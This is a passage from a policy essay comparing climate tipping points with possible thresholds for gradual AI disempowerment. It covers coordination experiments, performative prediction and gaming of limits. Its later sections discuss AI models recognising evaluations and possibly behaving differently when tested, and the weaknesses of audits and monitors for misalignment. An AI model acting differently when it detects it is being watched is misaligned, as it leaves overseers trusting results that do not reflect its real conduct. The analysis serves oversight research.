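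This is a serious argument that tipping is possible, and it supplies the kind of reinforcing feedback that the case for disempowerment depends on. It does not show where any actual society stands relative to the threshold. Nobody can combine its threshold with the 0.85 in *The enrichment paradox*, because its threshold concerns the accuracy of advice and the 0.85 is an abstract level of AI capability. Climate scientists can at least compare rival estimates of the Atlantic threshold in degrees.

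The ball equation shows how much the assumed numbers matter. Add a coefficient a for the strength of the reinforcing feedback:

dx/dt = ax − x³ + f

The left-hand valley now disappears when f reaches 2(a/3)^(3/2), which is the familiar 0.385 at a = 1, 0.136 at a = 0.5, and 0.707 at a = 1.5. Someone who knew the feedback only to within 50% could therefore narrow the threshold only to a fivefold range, even with exactly the right equation. Climate scientists narrow the range of such coefficients by measuring things like the sunlight that ice reflects, but the corresponding numbers in models of reliance on AI are mostly assumptions.

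A warning sign might help even if the threshold is unknown. As a system's stable state weakens, the system takes longer to recover from each small disturbance, and scientists look for this slowing in data from lakes and ocean currents. Abrams and colleagues caution in their 2026 review that the signal often fails with real data and does not appear when random disturbances or rapid change cause the tipping. The method is unlikely to work well for an economy that is adopting AI quickly, because it needs a settled state for comparison.

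### Uncertain location and missing quantity

Neither threshold can be located precisely, and the two differ here only in how uncertain they are. Nobody can say to within six degrees how much warming would make the Atlantic circulation collapse, yet governments still set temperature goals. Defenders of the comparison can fairly decline to give a more exact threshold for AI than climate scientists can give for the Atlantic circulation.

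The lack of an agreed quantity for AI disempowerment is a difference in kind, because without one, researchers can't give even a range for the threshold. Diplomacy could close part of this gap by settling on a measure. Global average temperature is a constructed figure, and the 1992 climate convention set its objective in terms of greenhouse gas concentrations, with temperature goals coming later. But negotiators could rely on physics to relate concentrations, temperature and melting ice. No theory yet connects the complexity of laws or the share of human-made videos to people's power over their future nearly as reliably.

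AI disempowerment also lacks a record of past crossings, which negotiators could not supply. Ice cores and ocean sediments preserve abrupt shifts in the ancient climate, and ecologists have watched many lakes turn murky. People have often lost influence, sometimes within a few years, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes still depended on human beings and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. These cases don't show what happens once a regime no longer depends on people. Even a record of past crossings might not locate the threshold. Thomas Schelling and others developed the original tipping model to explain how American neighbourhoods changed from white to Black, and Kopp and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether the evidence fits it, even with many neighbourhoods to study.

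Nobody can yet credibly claim to have found a natural threshold for disempowerment, but governments could set policy limits without one. Instead of using a single index, they could set separate limits on narrow things they can count, such as the share of police work that could continue if every officer refused to do it, or the share of welfare decisions that claimants cannot appeal to a human official with the power to overturn them. Each limit would need its own argument for why that number matters, and each would give somebody a reason to manipulate the number.

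## How does a threshold make parties cooperate, and when does it stop working?

A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it does best if the others cut and it does not. If every country acts on this, all end up worse off than if all had cut. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Companies and governments deciding how much to delegate to AI may be in a similar position because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, those that hold back fall behind those that do not.

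A threshold can change these incentives. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, considers a catastrophe that happens if countries' total cuts fall short of a known amount. Suppose each country would lose far more in the catastrophe than it pays for its share of the cuts. If all the others do their share, a country that shirks saves some money but brings on the catastrophe. No country can gain by changing course alone, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium, since no country can prevent the catastrophe alone. But every country prefers the safe equilibrium, so they only have to coordinate on it, and a treaty can help them do that.

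Barrett illustrates this with an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Six players start with €40 each, and if the group pays in less than €120, each has a 90% chance of losing whatever they have left. If all six sign a treaty to pay €20 each, they each keep €20. If one player refuses to sign, the other five do best to pay €84 between them. The holdout can then pay the missing €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and have a 10% chance of keeping €40, which is also worth €4 on average. Both options are worse than the €20 the holdout would have kept by signing. Only half of Milinski's groups reached €120, which Barrett thinks is almost certainly because the players weren't allowed to talk.

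### The threshold game

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg built a larger game to find out what happens when nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, use these rules:

1. Ten players each have €11 and can buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool. The chips stand for emission cuts. Ten of each player's chips cost €0.10 each, like ordinary abatement, and the other ten cost €1 each, like removing carbon dioxide from the air.
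2. Every chip in the pool pays every player €0.05, whoever bought it. This is the benefit of slowing gradual climate change.
3. If the pool falls short of the threshold, every player loses €15. (A separate €20, which players cannot spend on chips, ensures that nobody goes home in debt.)
4. The threshold lies between Qmin and Qmax, with every value equally likely. A computerised wheel picks it after everyone has paid.
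5. Before buying, each player proposes a target for the group and pledges a personal contribution. Neither is binding.

When the threshold is exactly 150 chips, each player can buy 15 for €6 and finish with €12.50. If nobody buys any, each player loses €4. A player who buys nothing while the other nine buy 15 each saves €6 but loses more than €15, so shirking leaves that player worse off.

Now suppose the threshold is uncertain and the pool already stands somewhere between Qmin and Qmax. Call the price of a costly chip cB, the payment its buyer gets from it b, and the loss X. One more chip raises the chance of avoiding the loss by 1/(Qmax − Qmin). A self-interested player buys it if the payment and the reduction in risk are together worth at least the price:

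b + X/(Qmax − Qmin) ≥ cB

Rearranging gives the condition for safe cooperation to be an equilibrium:

X ≥ (cB − b)(Qmax − Qmin)

The widest range at which it holds is the dividing line:

X/(cB − b) = 15/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

A range of 145 to 155 is 10 chips wide, so each extra chip within it cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to its buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gains €1.55 from a chip that costs €1, so players have reason to keep buying until the pool reaches 155 and the risk is gone.

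With a range of 140 to 160, each chip cuts the risk by only 5 points, so a buyer spends €1 to get €0.80. All ten players together get €8 from that chip, so the group benefits if somebody buys it, but nobody has a selfish reason to. If everyone stops buying costly chips, the pool cannot exceed 100, which is far short of 140, so the cheap chips no longer reduce the risk either and a selfish player stops buying those too. The average threshold is still 150, but widening the range by 10 chips has turned the coordination problem back into a prisoners' dilemma.

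If restraint required a greater sacrifice, or the perceived loss were smaller, the dividing line would be lower and parties would need to know the threshold more precisely. A larger loss would raise the line. If the loss were €100, the line would be at about 105 chips, and players facing a range of 100 to 200 would have reason to fill the pool to 200. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, report a similar result from earlier work by McBride, that wider uncertainty can raise contributions if the stakes are high enough.

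### What players did

The 2014 experiment tested the dividing line with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, using ten groups of ten for each range.

| Range of the threshold | Width | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average pool | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 0 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
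| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |

In the games with a threshold between 145 and 155 chips, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss had a 30 to 80% chance of avoiding it. In the games with a threshold between 140 and 160, no group had any chance. The highest total among them was 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold.

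The sharp drop comes between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicts. The experiment can't show that it comes at 15.8 rather than at 12 or 19, because nobody played those widths. The theory also predicted that players would contribute nothing at widths above 15.8, but they kept contributing, though far too little.

Pledges became less reliable as the range widened. Players facing a range of 100 to 200 pledged an average of 15.8 chips, slightly more than players who knew the threshold, but then bought an average of 7.7. In a questionnaire afterwards, most players who knew the threshold said they had used their pledges to signal what they would do, while most players beyond the dividing line said they had used theirs to get others to contribute.

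Even when the threshold is known, a group that aims exactly at it has no margin for a player who contributes less than promised. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) first ran the games with the certain threshold and the widest range. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, they trace both failures under certainty to a single player in each group who bought far fewer chips than promised.

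In the 2012 experiment, all ten groups succeeded when players knew the threshold but not the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. The average loss was still €15, and players responded to the average. Uncertainty about how bad AI disempowerment would be might therefore harm cooperation less than uncertainty about when it would happen, as long as people agreed it would be very bad on average.

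An uncertain threshold can still do some good. *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared a game whose threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips with a game that had no threshold, only the small payment for each chip. Groups bought 49 chips on average without a threshold and 77 with one. The extra chips did almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe, but they would have slowed gradual climate change. If human influence declines smoothly, belief in an uncertain threshold might also slow that decline, even if no threshold exists.

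### Warnings in the middle of the game

Real negotiations go on for decades, and scientists may learn more about a threshold along the way. To reflect this, the experiment in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) had 240 people in Australia play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player started with $40, could pay in $0, $2 or $4 a round, and lost 90% of what was left if the group's total payments fell short of the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and after round five some of these groups received an unexpected message that gave a narrower range with the same average.

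Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 made little difference, with 40% of groups reaching $120, compared with 30% of groups given no warning. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the figure to 70%, compared with 90% for groups that had known the threshold from the start. There were only ten groups of each kind, so the rise from 30% to 70% could be chance, but payments rose too much after the narrow warning to dismiss that increase as chance. Most groups given the narrow warning aimed for the middle of the range. Only 20% reached $132, which would have made them completely safe and required just $22 from each player instead of $20.

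A warning may also reveal that the threshold is nearer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell studied this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), with 750 people in groups of five and 25 groups for each version of the game. Each player had 40 tokens and the same ten rounds. In this game, a "nearer" threshold takes more tokens to avoid.

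| What groups knew about the threshold | Groups reaching 100 tokens | Groups reaching 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 exactly | 100% | not compared |
| 50 to 150 | 80% | not compared |
| 150 exactly | nearly all | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | nearly all | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 after round five | nearly all | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 after round five | 100% | 36% |

Both warnings made groups pay in much more during the second half. Warned groups nearly always reached 100, the old average threshold, but they were not reliably better at reaching 150 than groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start. Part of the difficulty was that the five players together could pay in at most 20 tokens a round, so a group with 50 tokens at half-time had to pay the maximum in every remaining round to reach 150.

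Knowing where the threshold is may not be enough to make people cooperate if staying on the safe side takes most of what they have. More than a third of groups failed even when they knew from the start that the threshold was 150. Success at that threshold left each player with 10 tokens on average, compared with 4 for someone who contributed nothing and let the group fail. At a threshold of 100, success left each player with 20.

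At the lower threshold, uncertainty had no significant effect on contributions. Groups facing a range of 50 to 150 contributed about as much as groups that knew the threshold was 100. Somewhat fewer of the groups facing the range reached 100 tokens, but the difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hurlstone and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the range was narrower than in earlier games. Their model predicts that, under this uncertainty, self-interested players would contribute about 66 tokens and a group acting in its common interest about 119, and the groups behaved more like the latter.

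I would therefore not treat the collapse in the 2014 experiment as a law. Its players made one decision and never found out how the others would respond. In the Australian game, which had ten rounds, groups that received no warning still had a 42% average chance of avoiding the loss, even though the threshold could fall anywhere from nothing to all the money they had. Governments and AI companies also deal with one another repeatedly, so there is some reason to expect more cooperation than the one-round game suggests. But the players in all these games knew the odds. Dannenberg and colleagues found that uncertainty still harms cooperation when players don't know them, and for AI disempowerment nobody can say what the odds are or where the range begins and ends.

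Waiting for a better warning is also risky. The best way to learn where a threshold lies may be to get closer to it, which leaves less time to stop. According to *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025), the statistical signs that a system is losing resilience can have other explanations.

### Who imposes the penalty?

When the threshold is certain, Barrett writes, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Much of the game depends on what this figure of speech describes: if total cuts fall short, the loss follows without a court, an inspector or a rival willing to pay for sanctions. A country cannot negotiate an exemption from the collapse of an ice sheet, and the threshold does not move when somebody finds a way round it. In the 2026 experiment the range did move, but the experimenters had scheduled the change and the players could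 not affect it.

A policy limit such as 2°C has a certain location, which in the game means a range of zero width, but the penalty for crossing it must come largely from other governments. A physical threshold carries an automatic penalty, but its location is uncertain. The safe equilibrium requires that parties know where the threshold is and expect a penalty for crossing it. In 2009, governments tried to meet both conditions by presenting 2°C in the Copenhagen Accord as "the scientific view". Barrett and Dannenberg observe that the cuts governments then promised virtually guaranteed that warming would exceed 2°C.

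Governments can create a credible penalty where nature does not supply one. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. A country that loses more from these restrictions than it gains by staying out wants to join, provided it expects others to join too. Governments have also made cooperation easier through technical standards that become more valuable as more countries adopt them. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of MARPOL, a treaty that limited how much oil tankers release into the sea.

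Governments could, for instance, refuse to buy from AI companies that exceed a limit on unsupervised decisions. Even if the limit were perfectly precise, officials would have to detect violations and be willing to punish them, and companies could lobby for exceptions or reorganise their work to comply on paper. If disempowerment had a threshold that nobody chose, its location would still depend on how companies, voters and governments behaved, and they can change their behaviour in response to a warning. An ice sheet that passed its threshold would collapse regardless of any treaty, which is a large part of why the threat of collapse can enforce cooperation well. AI disempowerment may have no equivalent.

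### From players to governments and AI companies

None of these experiments involved AI, and their connection even to climate policy is loose. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest, as a rough translation, that if the ice sheets tip somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, countries might all agree that 350 is the best limit and still let concentrations rise past 550. They add that applying the model to real cases would take more sophisticated versions and further research. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that it is hard to say what range of tokens corresponds to the uncertainty governments face. The dividing line of 15.8 poker chips results from the prices the experimenters chose, so it does not mean that scientists must locate real thresholds to within about 10%.

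The games also make the players more alike than governments or companies are. In the Barrett and Dannenberg games, everyone has the same money and suffers the same loss. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments that drop this assumption. In one by Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 88% of groups succeeded when all players had equal wealth and faced equal risk. When wealth was unequal and the rich faced the greater risk, 75% succeeded. When the poor faced the greater risk, only 13% did, because the rich did not cover what the poor could not pay. The last case may be closer to the situation with AI. The owners of a company that automates its offices may gain influence for years while its clerks lose theirs, and the owners decide how fast to automate.

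People must also believe that the catastrophe will happen. In Milinski's experiment, half the groups reached the target when missing it carried a 90% chance of loss. Only one in ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%. Many people would put the chance of severe AI disempowerment well below 90%, so they might not give up much even if they knew exactly where the threshold was.

Competition is another difference between the games and AI development. In the games, a player who refuses to buy a €1 chip saves €1, however many chips the others buy. An AI company that refuses to slow down can take customers from those that do, so it may gain more by refusing the more its rivals slow down. The games also leave out the deals that a few powerful parties can make among themselves. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, note that many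 people read the joint announcement by the United States and China before the Paris conference as an attempt to encourage less willing countries. Such deals might be easier in AI because only a few companies develop the most advanced systems, although millions of organisations decide how to use them.

For AI, the model only illustrates whether a change would make cooperation easier or harder, not by how much. One difference between climate and AI may increase what parties give up by holding back, or widen the range in which the threshold could lie. Either would make cooperation harder, though better measurement or added penalties might offset this. Another difference may undermine the assumption that the threshold stays fixed while the parties decide what to do. Narrowing the range would then not be enough, because the parties could move the threshold after researchers had found it.

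## What happens when the systems being measured respond to the threshold?

Unlike ice sheets, companies and governments change what they do when somebody measures them, and some AI systems behave differently when they recognise a test.

A limit is supposed to change behaviour, so a response to it is not a fault in itself. But in climate policy, the parties that respond are separate from the thing the limit protects. A treaty may lead a power company to close its coal plants or to hide their emissions, and either way the ice reacts only to the carbon dioxide that reaches the air. A limit on disempowerment would rely on measurements of the same firms and governments that respond to it. Their response could change the measurements, the influence people actually have, and the point at which losing more of that influence becomes dangerous.

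A strategic response is a change in behaviour meant to improve a score under a rule without reducing the danger. For example, a bank might meet a rule on human review by paying loan officers to sign whatever the software recommends.

### The layer that nobody can lobby

Climate policy has many strategic actors, such as the fossil-fuel companies that have lobbied against limits for decades. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. These gases harm lungs more than they harm the climate, but the case shows that cheating can deceive regulators for years while doing nothing to clean the air.

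Atmospheric measurements can also reveal cheating. Countries had reported that they had almost stopped making CFC-11, a gas that the Montreal Protocol bans because it destroys ozone. In 2018, atmospheric scientists used air samples that no company or ministry could alter, and found that the gas's concentration was falling more slowly than those reports implied. Later measurements traced much of the excess CFC-11 to eastern China.

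Absolute disempowerment, where people can no longer secure basic needs, does have physical signs, such as famine and rising death rates, that governments cannot easily hide for long. But these signs would appear very late, and they would not reveal relative disempowerment at all.

Electricity use is harder to hide than most things, since a large data centre can draw as much power as a city. But it only measures how much AI is running, and doesn't show whether the AI is forecasting the weather or deciding who gets a visa. Kulveit and colleagues treat consumer spending as a sign that people still steer the economy. Shops, banks and tax offices all keep records of this spending, but it could stay near 70% of US GDP even if software chose most of what households bought.

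The closest thing to a physical quantity in AI disempowerment is dependence on people, meaning whether a port, a tax office or an army would keep working if its people walked out. Dependence is hard to fake, because an employer cannot change it by redefining a category. But an employer can easily reduce it by buying machines, whereas no company can change the melting point of ice.

A non-physical check can work if the party being measured cannot control it. Countries that use the euro have agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP, a policy limit with no natural basis. Greece first forecast a 2009 deficit of 3.7%, and the final figure was above 15%. Lenders then stopped lending at rates Greece could afford, and Greece could not change that by restating its accounts. The lenders had money at stake, although they had also missed the problem for years. With disempowerment, workers,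 voters and citizens have the most at stake, but they would be losing the means to enforce anything just when they needed it.

### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, while at the Bank of England. He observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when officials use them for control. He was thinking of the link between the amount of money in circulation and the rest of the economy, which weakened once governments tried to use it to set policy. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

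Robert Lucas made a related argument in 1976 that does not depend on anyone cheating. Economists had estimated from past data how people respond to changes in the economy, then used those estimates to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people's responses depend on the policies they live under, so a new policy would change them. For example, unemployment had for years tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government deliberately allowed more inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect it and raise wages and prices to match, which would eliminate the extra jobs but keep inflation high.

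The Lucas critique applies to any threshold that researchers estimate from past use of AI. Suppose a bank makes 900 loans of $10,000 and 100 loans of $1 million, for a total of $109 million. In the past, similar banks let software decide a random 30% of their loans, which came to about 30% of the money. Researchers found that customers began to lose any real say at that level, so the government sets a limit of 25% to be cautious. The bank's most expensive staff handle the large loans, so automating those saves the most money. The bank gives the software all 100 of them and 150 small ones, which is 25% of its decisions. The software now controls $101.5 million, or 93% of the money. The bank reports its figures truthfully, but the old relationship between the share of decisions and the loss of influence no longer holds.

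The government could count the money lent instead of the number of loans, but the bank would then look for another loophole. The obvious remedy is to keep measuring and keep updating the limit. Whether this works depends on how strongly people respond to each update.

### Limits that follow behaviour

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For instance, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper works out when a model that is repeatedly updated in response to such changes settles down. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, list performative prediction among the feedback loops that make AI hard to regulate, citing algorithms that influence house prices by predicting them.

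Let θ be the published rule and D(θ) the way the population behaves under it. At each update, an analyst collects data on behaviour under the current rule and picks the new rule that fits those data best, meaning the one with the lowest average loss (a measure of error):

θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

A rule is stable if this procedure returns it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that updating converges to a single stable rule if

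ε < γ/β

Here ε is the population's sensitivity. If the rule moves by one unit, the distribution of people's behaviour moves by at most ε units. The strong convexity of the loss, γ, measures how sharply the error grows as the rule moves away from the best fit, so when γ is high, only rules close to the best fit do nearly as well. The smoothness constant, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the rule or the data change slightly. Each update multiplies the distance between any two starting rules by at most εβ/γ. If that product is below 1, the distance shrinks with every update, much as a feedback fades when its gain is below 1. For squared error, the most common loss, γ and β are equal, so the rule settles if the population's sensitivity is below 1.

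Suppose a government limits the percentage of a ministry's decisions that software makes without human review. Each year the actual percentage is 10 plus e times the previous limit, where e is the ministry's sensitivity to the limit. The government then resets the limit to that percentage. The percentage rises with the limit because a higher limit makes more automation look normal, and staff who might have done the reviewing leave.

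| Limit after | e = 0.5 | e = 0.9 | e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 reset | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 resets | 15 | 19 | 22 |
| 3 resets | 17.5 | 27.1 | 36.4 |
| 6 resets | 19.7 | 46.9 | 99.3 |
| Settles at | 20 | 100 | never |

When e is below 1, the limit settles at 10/(1 − e). When e is 0.9, it still settles, but at 100%, with software making every decision. When e is 1.2, each rise is larger than the last, and the limit would stop rising only when the ministry had no more decisions to hand over.

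A limit may therefore settle far above the safe level. Suppose the highest safe level is 12%. With e = 0.5, the limit passes 12% at the second reset and settles at 20%. After that, the ministry is exactly at its limit at every annual review, so the system appears to be working perfectly.

Perdomo and colleagues make a similar distinction between a stable rule and the best rule. They show that the two are close together if sensitivity is low and the loss meets certain conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), a later paper on the same problem, gives a case where updating converges on the rule with the largest error. In that case ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β, which is within the range that guarantees convergence. Even the best rule in this theory is only the one that predicts behaviour most accurately, and a rule could predict the behaviour of a thoroughly disempowered society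 without error.

A threshold can make every forecast wrong, because the response to the forecast jumps at the cutoff. Imagine a regulator that forecasts each year whether banks will supervise their software properly. If it forecasts that they will, it withdraws its inspectors and the banks stop supervising. If it forecasts that they won't, it sends inspectors in and the banks supervise properly. Every forecast turns out wrong, and a regulator that updates on the last result alternates between the two forever. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example with this structure, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff, as when schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. Penalties that rise gradually with the measured level would avoid the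 jump.

The condition on ε guarantees that updating settles under particular assumptions, but updating sometimes settles without it. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some non-convex losses, after slightly changing the assumption about how people respond. A more worrying assumption is that the same rule always produces the same response. Companies learn from experience how to get round a rule, and better AI may help them. If the 10 in the toy case grew by 1 every year, then even with e = 0.5 the limit would never settle and would eventually rise by about 2 points a year.

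The limit in the toy case drifts because the government resets it to whatever the ministry is doing, which suggests keeping the limit fixed instead. If the government fixed it at 12, the level would be 16, and everyone could see that the ministry was 4 points over. Measurements could still inform how officials enforce the limit, but the government would have to justify choosing 12 with an argument about what people need to keep control of.

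### Companies and the rules that bind them

AI companies can already influence the measures applied to them. The most familiar are benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 model's high rank on a popular chatbot leaderboard, but the ranked version was tuned for conversation and had not been released. The released version later ranked far lower. Safety tests have the same weakness. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test how reliably a model does what its developers intend, but that outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

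Some companies set their own danger thresholds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one for the point at which AI takes over research and development. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated version of this threshold among the changes since the previous report. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July. An update may well improve a threshold that no longer fits the technology, but it may also resemble the resets in the toy case. A company that writes the threshold, takes the measurements and decides when to update is poorly placed to reassure anyone that its update is an improvement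 rather than a reset.

Companies also help write the law. In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if serious harm was both foreseeable and imminent. Serious harm would mean death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

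This danger threshold has exact numbers, but gradual disempowerment could never cross it. A loss of influence spread over twenty years is not imminent, need not injure anyone, and is not among the listed causes. Leaving disempowerment out was not deceptive, since the draft dealt with different dangers, but whoever drafts a threshold decides which harms it can detect.

Safety advocates argued that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, The Next Web). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before Congress, and thought that business interests had won out over safety.

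Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that policymakers had asked what the company's proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and disputes this statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of California's AI safety law than the one that passed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another critical essay, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the company has taken safety measures at substantial cost to itself.

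Cimino's defence is probably accurate, and it describes the problem well. Legislators asked a company to draft rules for its own industry because the company understands the technology better than they do. This requires no bad faith. As AI does more of the economy's work, its makers will have more money and expertise to offer, which is how Kulveit and colleagues expect economic power to turn into political power. Oil-producing countries have shaped climate treaties too, but their influence hasn't changed how much heat carbon dioxide traps.

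### AI systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but recent AI models have come to recognise tests without anyone deliberately programming them to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it matters if a model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use.

When Anthropic audits its models, it checks whether they recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's assessment linked a choice the model made to signs that it was treating the situation as a test, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic's wording makes the true frequency unclear, and that the company gives almost no estimate of how much test recognition changes behaviour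 or in which direction. A model that recognises a test might become more careful, or it might do something odd because it assumes that nothing real is at stake. Without an estimate of the effect, nobody knows how far to correct the audit results.

Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

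That doubt is more serious than a high reading would be. A low reading is reassuring only if the instrument would have given a high reading in a dangerous situation. A thermometer stuck at 15°C is correct on mild days, but it would show the same temperature in a heatwave.

These tests look for behaviour such as sabotage, but the argument for gradual disempowerment does not require any AI system to misbehave. Test recognition is therefore an extra problem for a disempowerment threshold, and it would matter wherever a measure relied on observing AI systems at work. Suppose an auditor checks how often a welfare agency's software refers difficult cases to a human official. If the software refers 20% of them when the situation looks like an audit and 5% otherwise, the auditor will report four times as much human involvement as claimants usually get, even if nobody at the agency knows about the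 difference.

### What makes a limit hard to game

Defenders of thresholds have several replies, and the simplest is to choose measures that cost a lot to fake. Let C be what it costs a company to comply with a limit, K what it costs to fake compliance, p the chance that an auditor catches it, and F the fine. Faking pays if

K + pF < C

Suppose genuine review of loans costs a bank $10 million a year, hiring people to click "approve" costs $2 million, and the fine for faking review is $20 million. Faking saves the bank money on average unless the chance of detection is at least 40%. Now suppose the regulator stops counting signatures and instead plants deliberately bad recommendations among the real ones to see whether loan officers reject them. Airports similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into baggage scans. The bank can pass this test only if its officers read the recommendations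 carefully, so faking might cost $9 million, and a 5% chance of detection would be enough to remove the savings.

Better AI raises the cost of compliance, because a company that holds back gives up larger savings. If the cost of compliance, C, rises to $30 million and signatures still cost $2 million, the required chance of detection is 140%, so auditing cannot deter faking unless the fine rises too. With planted cases, if faking still costs 90% as much as compliance, the required chance is 15%. A measure that is expensive to fake therefore keeps working much longer than one that is cheap to fake, provided the regulator raises the fine as the savings grow.

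Planted test cases can check a narrow limit on a task where some answers are clearly wrong. They would not show whether voters influence a government, because nobody can stage a national election as a test.

Another reply is to use several indicators at once. If three indicators each have a 30% chance of missing a serious loss of influence, and they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If one cause can make them all fail together, the chance may be as high as 30%. A review by METR (2026) in May shows the value of outside evidence. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that catastrophic risk from its Opus 4.6 model automating research was very low. METR found that the survey was small and poorly framed, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the company's evidence alone,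 but accepted it because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research.

Independent indicators of disempowerment are difficult to obtain. If a handful of companies supply the software that runs banks, edits the news and advises ministers, indicators for the economy, culture and politics may share one source of error. Kolt and colleagues warn that failures in widely used AI models may be correlated for this reason. They also expect that regulators may have to rely on automated oversight, because there are too many systems for people to check, and the overseeing software could share the faults of the software it checks. Indicators are more likely to be independent if organisations with opposed interests, such as a trade union and an employers' federation, collect them.

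Unannounced audits would stop companies from preparing for an inspection. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating by using portable equipment to measure its cars' emissions on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test. The equivalent for AI is to examine records of ordinary work, such as a random sample of last year's welfare decisions, instead of staging a situation that a model might recognise as a test. Auditors would need access to those records, and whoever grants it can limit what the public learns.

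METR ran into this limit in its most thorough study so far. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers a great deal of internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The commercial reason may be genuine, and so may the safety reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would speed it up, but the committee still has to take METR's judgement on trust.

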